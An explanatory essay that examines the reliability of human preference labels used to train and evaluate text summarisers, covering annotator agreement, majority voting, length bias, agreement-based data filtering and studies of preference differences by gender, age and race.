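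Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, which is more than the agreement within each group would predict. On the same subset, two annotators agreed only 69% of the time, while the figure for two researchers was 73%. If everyone in each group had the same fixed error rate, these figures would imply agreement of about 71% between an annotator and a researcher. Sampling error may explain some of the gap, since the researchers' own figure has a standard error of four points. The rates may also cover different comparisons, or the researchers' labels may have overlapped mostly with those of the better annotators. The gap therefore does not show that annotators had learned the researchers' standard better than the researchers knew it themselves. For the dataset as a whole, the 73% estimate is safer to use.

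Agreement also depended heavily on which summaries were being compared. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same model trained on human feedback, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which paired a weaker model's summary with a human-written one. Agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

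Annotators agreed less often as the summariser improved. For pairs of summaries from a larger model without feedback training, two annotators agreed 71% of the time. After feedback training they agreed 60% of the time, though with a standard error of six points. When both summaries are decent, fewer choices are based on an obvious fault, and more are based on the annotator's own preferences or a guess. Summarisers have improved a great deal since 2020, so comparisons between two current ones are probably even closer.

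### Error or taste

Where enough annotators had judged the same comparison in the training data, Stiennon and colleagues took a majority vote of three. This raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They describe the vote as a way to get more reliable labels, which suggests that the dissenters had made mistakes. A simple calculation, not in their paper, shows that the figures would look the same if no annotator had made a mistake.

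Suppose each comparison has a prevailing answer, and everyone, researchers included, independently gives it 83% of the time. Two people agree if both give that answer or both miss it:

$$0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.72$$

A vote of three produces the prevailing answer if at least two people give it:

$$0.83^3 + 3 \times 0.83^2 \times 0.17 \approx 0.92$$

The chance that this vote matches a fourth person is then:

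$$0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17 \approx 0.78$$

These results are close to the 72% and 77% that OpenAI observed. The same reasoning works for the annotators alone. On the small model's summaries, they agreed with each other 69% of the time, which implies that one of them should match a vote of three others about 74% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues found 74%.

Random error fits the data well, but so would real differences in taste. Suppose that nobody errs, and that on each comparison 17% of people consistently prefer the less popular summary. A person picked at random still gives the majority's answer 83% of the time, so the expected agreement rates are the same. The vote of three matches a fourth person more often than a single person does because it is more likely to reflect the majority's taste, which the fourth person usually shares.

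The two explanations differ only on measurements that these agreement rates leave out:

| | Two people agree | Vote of three matches a fourth | A person repeats their own choice | Two particular people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone errs at random 17% of the time | 72% | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Tastes are settled, and a different 17% dissent each time | 72% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Tastes are settled, and the same 17% always dissent | 72% | 78% | 100% | 100% or 0% |

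Real annotators presumably fall between these extremes. Repeat judgements would help to show where, as would comparing particular pairs of annotators. The TL;DR comparisons include annotator identifiers, which make comparing pairs possible in principle, but most of the comparisons have only one judgement.

If the 17% are mistakes, voting removes most of them. But if they reflect a minority's tastes, voting cuts that minority's share of the record from 17% to about 8%, and training a summariser on the result gives those tastes even less weight.

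OpenAI also tried removing suspect data, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence choices were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the model. Leaving out annotators who agreed less often with others did not help either.

If those annotators had mostly been clicking at random, removing them should have helped a little. Losing their data would have done little harm, because doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1%. The result therefore suggests that their choices contained real information, but it doesn't show that they had different tastes. An annotator who is right 65% of the time is still informative, and random mistakes tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons. OpenAI had also fired the weakest annotators during the project, so the worst work may already have stopped.

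### Researchers as the standard

There is a good case for checking annotators against researchers. Someone has to decide what the task is, and researchers who never compare their annotators' choices with their own intentions may discover the difference only in the finished model, as OpenAI did in 2019. To make the comparison, researchers have to do the task themselves, defend their choices and write down what they want, and they may find that they were wrong and the annotators were right.

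In 2019 annotators preferred the first three sentences of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the human-written summaries. OpenAI reported that its researchers disagreed, because they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. In 2020 a new group of annotators showed the same preference. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 143 cases and read the annotators' explanations for the 20 in which the opening sentences had won by three points or more on a seven-point scale. The human-written summary left out a key point of the article in 13 of the 20 cases and contained information that was not in the article in 10. The researchers concluded that the annotators' judgements were reasonable.

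Those 20 cases were the most lopsided, and they aren't evidence about the Reddit summaries. But they suggest that some of what the researchers attributed to shortcuts in 2019 may have been sound judgement. They also show that it can be worth investigating a disagreement before retraining the annotator.

Like any screening for agreement on what is important, this check can't validate the researchers' own taste. If they valued detail more than most Reddit readers do, they would still find high agreement among the annotators they had trained and kept. High agreement shows that the training worked, but readers might still dislike the summaries.

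The training seems to have worked. On the small model's summaries, the larger reward model agreed with the researchers 78% of the time and with the annotators only 71% of the time, even though annotators had supplied its training data. One likely reason is that learning from many people's choices averages out their mistakes and quirks and leaves what they had in common. After months of feedback from the researchers, that would include much of the researchers' standard.

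The final tests have a similar problem. People preferred summaries from OpenAI's larger feedback-trained model to those the Reddit posters had written about 70% of the time. In *On learning to summarize*, a LessWrong post, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the people in these tests were apparently the annotators who had supplied the training data. Those annotators would be likely to prefer the output of a model trained on their own preferences. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this kind of test "perilous" in 2019, because a model can learn the quirks of the people who grade it.

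OpenAI also ran some tests that depend less on taste. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. Like the planted errors in other studies, these swaps tested whether the model could detect a factual mistake, not how much detail a good summary should have.

### Settling length with a limit

OpenAI dealt with that question by restricting length. The researchers kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and asked for new summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words.

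Within that limit, annotators tended to prefer longer summaries. OpenAI reports that its models adapted by writing summaries as long as the limit allowed. To estimate how much this had helped, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from which system had written each summary and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. With the lengths set equal, the larger model's win rate over the human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%.

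Annotators mildly preferred longer summaries, and the reward model that guided training favoured length more strongly. In one test, annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

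For example, the feedback-trained model's summary of the post about the beach date includes the cycling, the nerves and the excitement, and ends with "Thanks!". The summary from a model of the same size without that training leaves all of these out and includes only the questions of what to bring and what to do. With a limit of 100 tokens, the same annotators would probably have pushed the model towards even longer summaries, without anyone changing their mind about what a good summary is.

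OpenAI changed its approach when it moved on to summaries of books, with a similar training process and many of the same annotators. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to judge each summary against its own length. Annotators comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one were to treat those lengths as budgets and decide which summary had used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality, and the models seldom reached their limits. The new question kept annotators from rewarding length for its own sake, but it also kept them from expressing a view on how long a summary should be, which the researchers continued to decide.

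### Who the annotators were

Stiennon and colleagues asked their annotators to fill in a voluntary survey, and 21 did, about a quarter of the contractors OpenAI had hired. Of those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, with one person each from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. Women made up 62%. Two thirds were under 40 and none was 60 or over. About 85% had a university degree.

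So few annotators answered the survey that each one accounts for about five percentage points, and those who volunteered may not be typical of the rest. The survey still gives some idea of whose preferences the dataset contains. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, and people of different ages and countries might well disagree about which details in them matter. The annotators' instructions explained what Reddit was and what its slang meant, so OpenAI evidently did not expect them to be regular users of the site.

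The researchers write that a model's annotators should include members of the groups it will affect, and that these people should also help define good behaviour. For tasks more complex than summarisation, where people might disagree about what the model should do, they say it is probably wrong to treat researchers' labels as the gold standard. Wu and colleagues repeat the warning and ask "what or who should we align our models to?"

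Both papers make an exception for summaries, on the grounds that it is fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good one. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI's own researchers, who had written the definition, disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs in the first row of the table before discussing them. Summaries of Reddit posts also clearly affect the people who write and read the posts. OpenAI could have asked some of them to judge a sample, which would have tested the researchers' standard against opinions it had not shaped.

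Nor can anyone use the survey to find out whether annotators' backgrounds affected their choices, because it was anonymous and its answers can't be linked to individual annotators in the dataset. An outside researcher can follow one annotator's choices across comparisons, but can't tell that person's nationality or age from the survey.

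## Google's test of training on agreed and disputed comparisons

OpenAI's reward model did not improve when the company left out annotators who often disagreed with others. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Google researchers Gooding and Mansoor (2023) sorted the same TL;DR comparisons by whether annotators agreed on each pair, instead of by annotator. They trained reward models on agreed pairs, disputed pairs, and mixtures of the two. A mixture produced the most accurate model, and the disputed pairs produced the least accurate. Their explanation is that annotators split when two summaries are about equally good, but the results would look the same if annotators had wanted different things from a summary.

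### What a split vote can teach

Gooding and Mansoor print two pairs of summaries from the dataset, each with 22 votes. The first pair is about someone planning a road trip across the US. In one summary, the person asks whether to revisit childhood places or go somewhere new. In the other, they ask for the best route before asking the same question. The annotators split 11 to 11.

In the second pair, the writer is dating a married man who still lives with his wife. One summary leaves out that he and his wife have separated, and includes a confusing sentence about what friends see when they look at the writer. The other, which won 22 to 0, mentions the separation and says plainly that the friends don't support the relationship.

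A reward model can learn different things from these votes depending on how the researcher feeds them in. If it trains on every vote, it learns from the road-trip pair to score the two summaries equally. This is useful because, on average, these annotators gave no credit for the question about the route. From the other pair, the model learns to score the winning summary much higher, but not whether to reward its clarity, its mention of the separation or the fact that it starts with "I".

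Many projects instead keep one label per pair, and an 11–11 vote has no majority. Someone then has to pick a winner arbitrarily, and that pick determines whether the model learns that asking about the route makes a summary better or worse. Gooding and Mansoor do not explain how they labelled evenly split pairs. If they used single labels, many of the labels in their most disputed set were close to random, and a model trained on them would do badly whatever the reason for the split.

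### Four training sets

The researchers first discarded every comparison that only one annotator had judged. From the rest they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each:

- **High agreement:** the pairs with the highest agreement, giving priority to those with the most judgements.
- **Low agreement:** the pairs with the lowest agreement, with the same priority.
- **Spread:** pairs chosen to cover the range of agreement levels in the original data.
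- **Random:** pairs drawn without regard to agreement.

The researchers trained a copy of T5-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter language model, as a reward model on each of the four sets. They then tested all four reward models on 1,267 other comparisons, drawn at random.

The model trained on the spread set improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The low-agreement model improved more slowly and finished well behind the other three. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a reward model benefits from training on both easy and hard examples. They compare this to a curriculum, although a curriculum starts with easy lessons and they do not describe putting the comparisons in any order.

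The paper plots accuracy as a curve without giving figures, so it is hard to judge how much the spread set helped. With 1,267 test items, each model's accuracy has a standard error of a little over one percentage point, so small gaps could be due to chance. Gooding and Mansoor say in one place that the spread set beat all the others, and in another that the spread and random sets both reached the highest accuracy. They acknowledge that these two sets contained a similar mix of agreement levels, because relatively few comparisons had repeat judgements to choose from. A project that picked its comparisons at random would therefore have done about as well as one that balanced them by agreement level.

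The test may also have favoured the spread and random models, because a random sample of comparisons contains easy and hard pairs in roughly the proportions they were trained on. The high-agreement model was trained on few hard pairs. Its lower accuracy might mean that agreed pairs are less useful for training, or only that the test included hard pairs.

Agreement is also a crude measure when few people have voted. If 70% of all annotators would prefer one summary, two picked at random will still look unanimous 58% of the time, while five will do so only 17% of the time. Giving priority to pairs with many judgements reduced this problem in the high- and low-agreement sets, but it also made those sets differ from the random one in the number of judgements per pair, as well as in agreement.

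### Which qualities the models rewarded

Gooding and Mansoor also had each reward model score the news summaries in SummEval, and compared the scores with the experts' ratings. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of all pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means the rankings agree on about seven pairs in eight. The table gives the results for the most accurate version of each model, with the word-overlap measure ROUGE-1 for comparison.

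| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The high-agreement model came closest to the experts on consistency, meaning whether the article supports the summary. The spread model came closest on relevance and coherence. Gooding and Mansoor say that experts and non-experts disagree substantially on these two scales and that automatic measures do worst on them. They take the results as evidence that the level of agreement in the training data affects which qualities a reward model learns. The idea is appealing because people can check a summary's accuracy against the article, so most annotators should agree in rejecting inaccurate summaries,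 while a model could learn what counts as important only from comparisons that divide annotators more evenly.

The random set casts doubt on this reading. It had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread set, yet its model scored 0.69 on consistency, against 0.35 for the spread model. Agreement levels can hardly explain this gap of 0.34, which probably comes from the particular comparisons in each set or from chance differences in training. The gap between the high-agreement and spread models was only slightly larger, at 0.40. On relevance, the spread model led the high-agreement model by 0.23, but it also led the random model by 0.14.

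Each correlation is also based on little data. Gooding and Mansoor compare their figures with SummEval's published figures for other automatic measures, which were correlations between average scores for whole systems. If theirs are of the same kind, each is based on fewer than 20 systems, and a measure unrelated to the experts' ratings would often score 0.2 or −0.2 by chance. The low-agreement model's poor result is more convincing because the model came last on all four qualities. However, an earlier version of that model beat the spread model on consistency, 0.41 to 0.22.

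### The effect on generated summaries

To test whether these differences affected the summaries a model writes, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a much smaller summariser, T5-small, on Reddit posts. They measured how much its summaries overlapped with the posters' own, using three versions of ROUGE that count shared words, shared pairs of adjacent words and the longest shared sequence. The spread set led to the highest scores on all three before the summariser began to overfit, and the low-agreement set led to the lowest. Training with the high-agreement model did not improve scores for word pairs or the longest shared sequence.

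Google's researchers conclude that a reward model trained only on clear wins may learn superficial signs of quality. That could be right, but overlap with the posters' summaries is weak evidence for it, and nobody compared the new summaries by reading them. OpenAI's annotators had usually preferred its best model's summaries to the posters' own, so a summariser can please people more by writing summaries that are less like the posters'.

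### A small gap in quality or a difference in taste

Gooding and Mansoor illustrate their account of disagreement with imitations of the *Mona Lisa*. Everyone will pick the same copy if one is good and the other is terrible, but people will disagree if both are passable. They recommend using software to create and label pairs in which one summary is clearly better, such as a grammatical summary and an ungrammatical one, so that annotators can spend their time on harder comparisons.

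The road-trip vote fits this account whether each of the 22 annotators found the summaries about equally good and more or less guessed, or 11 firmly wanted the question about the route and 11 firmly wanted the shorter summary. The reward model would learn equal scores either way. But a reader will be content with either summary if they are equally good, whereas if tastes differ, whichever one the system produces will disappoint half its readers.

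Gooding and Mansoor cannot tell these cases apart, because they infer the gap in quality from the same vote that the gap is supposed to explain. They had no separate measure of quality for the disputed pairs and did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice. One way to check would be to use the annotator identifiers in the dataset. If the people who wanted the question about the route also tended to choose the more detailed summary of other posts, taste would be the better explanation.

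How strongly annotators prefer their choices can also help show whether they disagree because the options are close in quality. Zhang and colleagues checked this in their two sets of preferences between chatbot answers. They did not count a pair as a disagreement if every annotator was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed on 39% of all pairs in one set and 24% in the other. On 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer while another strongly preferred the other. A small gap in quality does not explain those cases well, though careless judgements might account for some of them. OpenAI's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred a summary, so a similar check on summaries should be possible.

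The TL;DR votes may also understate differences in taste among readers because of how OpenAI trained its annotators. They might vote unanimously because one summary was obviously better, or because they had all learned the same lesson in training. A second dataset, from annotators with different training, would help show which of Gooding and Mansoor's findings depend on the TL;DR data.

### Later tests of filtering

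Research since 2023 mostly supports the finding that the closest pairs make the worst training data, but offers much less support for the idea that a spread of agreement levels is better than clear wins. Few of these studies had several human votes per pair, so most estimate closeness from the difference between a reward model's scores for the two texts.

Simulations show why filtering helps in some cases and not in others. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), also at Google, treated one reward model's scores for Reddit summaries as the truth and added errors to the resulting choices. They then trained a summariser on these choices using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. When errors were concentrated in close pairs, dropping those pairs improved the summariser,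 even though this removed more than half the data. When errors were equally likely in all pairs, filtering didn't help, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. Very strict filtering made the summariser worse in every case.

It would therefore make sense that filtering didn't help OpenAI if its annotators' mistakes were spread evenly. But Gao and colleagues assume that every pair has a correct winner, so in their simulation a dissenting vote is always an error.

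Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report the closest later experiment with real summary preferences in *Less is More*. They also used sets of 2,000 TL;DR comparisons, selected with a reward model from outside the project. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO and used GPT-4 to judge the models' summaries of 400 posts.

| Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% |
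| Outside model scored the annotator's choice much higher | 66.25% |
| Outside model scored both summaries about the same | 42% |
| Outside model scored the annotator's choice much lower | 22% |
| Whole dataset | 36.75% |

Here, training on the clear wins beat training on the random mixture by about 20 points, the opposite of what Gooding and Mansoor's account would predict. Training on the close pairs did only slightly worse than training on random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The two experiments differ in how they trained, selected and tested, so one doesn't refute the other. Deng and colleagues also defined a "clear win" differently, keeping the pairs on which the annotator's choice matched the outside model's. This would remove annotators' mistakes, but also choices that differed from the model's because of taste.

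The result depended heavily on the choice of model. When the researchers estimated the gap with a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset, training on the clearest wins gave a win rate of only 30.75%. Training on pairs that looked clear by both estimates together gave 83.25%.

Studies of chatbot preferences have had mixed results. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, got the best chatbots by keeping the 40% to 60% of pairs with the largest estimated preference gaps, depending on the language model. For one model, the GPT-4 win rate rose from 80% with the full data to 90%. Keeping fewer pairs sometimes gave worse results, and they suspect the reward model had learned too simple a preference, much as Gooding and Mansoor had warned. However, reward models trained on the filtered data were no more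 accurate on test comparisons.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues call earlier findings contradictory. Assuming access to a reward model that was always right, they found that pairs with large reward gaps consistently made better training data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours difficult pairs, and reports that a well-chosen 10% of the data often matched or beat the full set. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that close pairs can destabilise training that contrasts the two answers, but are useful if the model learns to imitate the preferred one. That seems plausible for the road-trip summaries, since either would be a decent example to copy.

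The most direct test with human votes is in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about a chatbot trained to be engaging. Three annotators judged each pair of responses. The developers trained one reward model on unanimous pairs only, another on every vote, and a third on one randomly chosen vote per pair. On unanimous test pairs, the models were right 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% of the time respectively, compared with 66.8% before training. Including disputed pairs therefore made almost no difference, although the developers warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

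Their results also show that disputed test data can hide progress. The same three models scored between 58.9% and 60.2% when tested against one random vote per pair, close to the 59.0% before training. Gooding and Mansoor's random test sample also included disputed pairs, which may have obscured real differences between their models.

Weighting offers a way to keep disputed pairs without treating them as clear wins. If a share $p$ of annotators chose summary $a$, and $d$ is the model's score for $a$ minus its score for $b$, a project could train on the loss

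$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The proportion $p$ is hard to estimate. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 judgements for an evenly divided pair. The road-trip pair, with 22 votes, has a margin of error of about 21 points, and OpenAI usually collected only one vote per pair.

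## Ratings by gender, age and race: the Wikipedia biography study

An evenly split vote would be more informative if researchers knew who had voted each way. In *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021) recorded the gender, age and race of American crowd workers who summarised Wikipedia biographies or chose between machine-made summaries of them. They concluded that state-of-the-art summarisation was biased towards some groups and "therefore fundamentally unfair".

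That conclusion combines three claims: that groups differ on average, that a person's group predicts their choices, and that a system serves some groups worse than others. Jørgensen and Søgaard have modest evidence for the first claim and very little for the other two.

The researchers took the opening paragraphs of 975 biographies, 700 of men and 275 of women, and kept at most five sentences of each. Two systems then cut each text to two or three sentences. Both are extractive, meaning they copy whole sentences instead of writing new ones. TextRank (2004) needs no training; it treats the sentences as a network and picks the most central ones, much as Google's PageRank ranks web pages by the links between them. MatchSum (2020) uses the language model BERT to represent texts as lists of numbers, and picks the set of sentences whose numbers are closest to those of the whole text.

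MatchSum was expected to be much better than TextRank. On news articles, it scored 0.44 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with a human-made one, while TextRank scored 0.33.

### Whose sentences MatchSum picked

In one experiment, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers copied out the three sentences of a biography that they considered most important. This produced 1,185 summaries, 76% by white workers. Jørgensen and Søgaard grouped Black (11%), American Indian (5%), Asian (4%) and Hispanic (4%) workers together because each group was small. They then measured how much MatchSum's summaries overlapped with each group's. The table also gives ROUGE-L, the version based on the longest shared sequence.

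| Who picked the sentences | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.436 | 0.347 |
| White women | 0.418 | 0.338 |
| Non-white women | 0.371 | 0.291 |
| Non-white men | 0.347 | 0.254 |

Jørgensen and Søgaard report that the scores for white men were significantly higher than those for any other group. Most of the variation is associated with race. Men as a whole scored 0.417 on ROUGE-1 and women 0.407, and both scored 0.326 on ROUGE-L.

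The gap could mean that MatchSum tends to select what white people consider important in a biography, but it may not be specific to MatchSum, since Jørgensen and Søgaard give no TextRank scores for this experiment. Any system will score lower against people whose picks vary more, and picks might well vary more in a category that combines four racial groups. Careless picking would also lower the scores. Most biographies had only one human summary, so the data can't show how much members of a group agreed with each other.

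The scores are also low for every group. If a worker picks three of five equally long sentences at random, a system that picks two will cover 40% of the worker's choice on average, and one that picks three will cover 60%. Words that sentences share push the overlap higher. Even white men's 0.436 is therefore roughly what random picking would produce, so it is hard to treat the scores as a measure of shared priorities.

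To remove bad work, Jørgensen and Søgaard included a control question, checked that the sentences came from the biography, and discarded answers from workers who finished much faster than average. According to the project's data notes, *Summary Creation* (2020), someone also rejected poor answers, such as nonsense, by hand. A worker who took their time and copied three sentences without thinking about which were important would still pass these checks.

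Race may also stand in for education. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports that annotators' accuracy on a reading comprehension task differed by race, and links this to unequal access to education in the United States. Jørgensen and Søgaard did not record education, though they suggest that later studies should.

### Which system people preferred

In the other experiment, workers saw both systems' summaries of a biography and picked the one they preferred. They also scored each summary for fluency, informativeness and usefulness. Each biography received two judgements, for a total of about 1,950. White raters made 71% of the judgements and Black raters made 19%. Of the raters, 40% were women and 37.5% were under 30.

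| Raters | Preferred TextRank | Preferred MatchSum | Neither recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 30 and over | 37.9% | 56.5% | 5.6% |
| Women under 30 | 48.1% | 45.4% | 6.5% |
| Men, 30 and over | 39.7% | 51.1% | 9.2% |
| Men under 30 | 39.6% | 53.1% | 7.3% |
| Black raters under 30 | 49.0% | 43.1% | 7.8% |

Most groups preferred MatchSum. Jørgensen and Søgaard highlight the two exceptions, reporting that women under 30 and Black raters under 30 significantly preferred TextRank (p < 0.01).

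The study had too few judgements for TextRank's lead to be statistically significant among young women or young Black raters. Among young women the lead was 2.7 points, which would not be significant even if all 1,950 judgements had come from them. Among young Black raters it was 5.9 points, which would need well over 1,000 judgements to reach p < 0.01, and Black raters of all ages supplied only about 370.

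The researchers may have meant that these groups differed from other raters, which is more plausible, since young women chose TextRank about nine points more often than everyone else. But they also compared groups using a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for multiple tests. Nine groups met that threshold, including raters aged 30 and over, white men, American Indians and Asians under 30, but not young women or young Black raters.

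A safer reading is that these two groups were about evenly split, while most others leaned towards MatchSum. As with the road-trip vote, an even split could reflect real preferences, indifference or random clicking.

The small number of judgements is a further problem. The percentages for young Asian and young Hispanic raters are consistent with totals of just 41 and 27 judgements. Young Asian raters stand out most for favouring neither system in 27% of their judgements, but that is only 11 judgements, and one worker could have made them all. Jørgensen and Søgaard don't report how many people took part. Steen and Markert's simulations showed how easily a few people's preferences can be mistaken for a real difference between systems, and the same can happen with differences between groups.

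The table that gives the figures for young Black raters also contains errors. White raters under 30 and those 30 and over have identical figures: 43.6% for TextRank, 53.5% for MatchSum and 2.9% for neither. The repetition appears in both the anonymous version of *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race* submitted for review and the version released under the researchers' names in October 2021. It looks like a copying mistake, so the figures are unusable for at least one of the age groups. The row for older American Indians also looks wrong, because its percentages require at least 80 judgements, but American Indians of all ages supplied only about 45, or 2.3% of the total.

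The table of quality scores by age has a different problem, which is that some of its averages are inconsistent. Raters under 30 gave TextRank an average informativeness score of 0.77 across all biographies, but 0.86 for biographies of men and 0.83 for biographies of women. The overall average has to lie between the other two. Jørgensen and Søgaard use this table to argue that younger raters scored summaries lower, but only when the biography was about a woman. That finding is best set aside until someone recalculates the scores from the raw data.

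The researchers also found significant differences between many groups of raters on biographies of men, but only between white and non-white raters on biographies of women. They note that this is partly because they had fewer judgements for women's biographies (585) than for men's (1,409).

### Opening sentences and negation

To explain the preferences, Jørgensen and Søgaard trained a simple logistic regression classifier for each group that had ranked the systems differently. It predicted the group's choices from 149 features of each summary. Of these, 145 recorded whether the summary contained a particular common word, such as "the" or "not". The others were average word length, variety of vocabulary, complexity, and whether the summary included the biography's first sentence. The researchers then examined the 20 most important features for each group.

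Young women and young Black raters tended to choose TextRank's summary when it included the biography's first sentence or contained a negation. TextRank included the first sentence in more than half of its summaries, twice as often as MatchSum did.

The first sentence of a Wikipedia biography usually says who the person is. A summary that begins "He did not return to politics after 1974" is not much use without that information. Jørgensen and Søgaard suggest that these raters wanted summaries to include it, but that doesn't explain why they wanted it more than older raters did.

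Familiarity with the subject might explain the age difference. A rater who has already heard of the politician can do without the introduction, and younger raters may have recognised fewer of the names. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), readers who knew little about a topic preferred simpler summaries, while knowledgeable readers more often skipped parts of the simple ones. Jørgensen and Søgaard did not ask raters whether they knew the person in the biography, so a difference in familiarity between age groups would appear in their data as an effect of age.

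The explanation for negation is more speculative. People tend to treat negated sentences as less important, and Jørgensen and Søgaard suggest that young women and young Black raters may do this less. But they report that American Indian and Asian raters also often preferred TextRank's summaries containing negation, so the effect isn't limited to the two groups their explanation covers.

Young women and young Black raters each supplied at most a few hundred judgements, so some of the 298 features will look important by chance. The researchers don't say how well their classifiers predicted choices outside the training data. Researchers could get more convincing evidence by showing people the same summary with and without the opening sentence and checking whether the gap between age groups changes.

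### Averages and individuals

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the biography study. The closest newer work on summaries is a master's thesis, *Findings on Preferences Between Human and Artificial Data Summaries* (Swedin, 2025), which compared short human-written and AI-generated descriptions of data on subjects such as ice cream sales and share prices. Women without a STEM background preferred the human-written descriptions, and men with one preferred the AI-generated ones. This is some evidence that preferences vary with gender and education together, but the study used only 16 pairs of summaries and four human writers.

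Research on chatbots is much larger. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and Britain compare 28 models. They modelled the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together to avoid attributing a preference common among the young to an ethnic group with more young people. Age affected rankings most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

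The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits people for studies like this one. Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so small differences in preference could move them several places. People also judged conversations they had chosen themselves, so young and old may have asked for different things. Still, this study is better evidence for average differences between age groups than anything in the biography study. Petrova and colleagues did not examine gender.

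Gillick and Liu had warned against using non-experts to evaluate summaries. Jørgensen and Søgaard take the objection to be that lay people's views vary too much, and reply that this variation is "a product of social differences" and something researchers should worry about. Their reply usefully challenges the assumption that disagreement means bad work. But to show that social differences explain the variation, they would need to show that people in the same group mostly agree.

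The study's own figures suggest instead that almost all the disagreement is between people of the same age and gender. If men and women were equally likely to be under 30, someone who always guessed that a rater chose MatchSum would be right about 52% of the time. Knowing every rater's age and gender, and so guessing TextRank for young women, would add only about 0.4 percentage points.

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual will do from a group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on judgements of toxic comments. They added components for annotators' social groups to a model that predicts individual annotators' labels, but its predictions did not significantly improve.

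Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger test in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five American datasets containing 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education. Other versions also received an identifier for the person, with or without the demographic details.

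Demographic details slightly improved the model's predictions when it had already seen other ratings by the same people. The annotator identifier helped much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. Demographics barely helped for people whose ratings the model had never seen.

The researchers found out why by looking at whose ratings the model predicted better. The gains were largest for annotators with unique profiles, and there was no consistent improvement for those who shared a common profile with many others. If only one annotator in the data is an Asian man in his sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies him, and the model can use it to learn his habits.

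None of the five tasks involved summaries, and other characteristics might predict more. But gender and race seem more likely to affect what people find offensive than which sentences they want in a biography, so it would be surprising if demographics predicted individual choices between summaries well.

Chatbot developers face the same limit when they try to tailor answers. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to several versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. For some people, one version was given their age, gender, employment status and similar details in its prompt. For others, that version was also given a profile drawn from their past conversations and ratings. The extra information made little difference. People preferred models trained on preference ratings to models prompted in either way, even when the ratings came from the whole pool of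 participants.

### Whether a system serves a group worse

Even a well-established difference in preferences would not show that a summariser serves one group worse. A young reader might prefer TextRank's summary but learn just as much from MatchSum's. The sentence-picking experiment comes closer to measuring this, since a summary that leaves out what a reader considers important arguably serves that reader badly, but the experiment's scores are too hard to interpret.

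A stronger test would measure what readers get from a summary. Karell, Shu and colleagues asked people factual questions after they read about historical topics. Those who read AI-generated summaries remembered more than those who read Wikipedia articles or blog posts by experts, and the benefit appeared across groups defined by gender, race, income and education. The benefit could still be larger in some groups than in others, so supporting a claim about fairness would require comparing the size of the gains.

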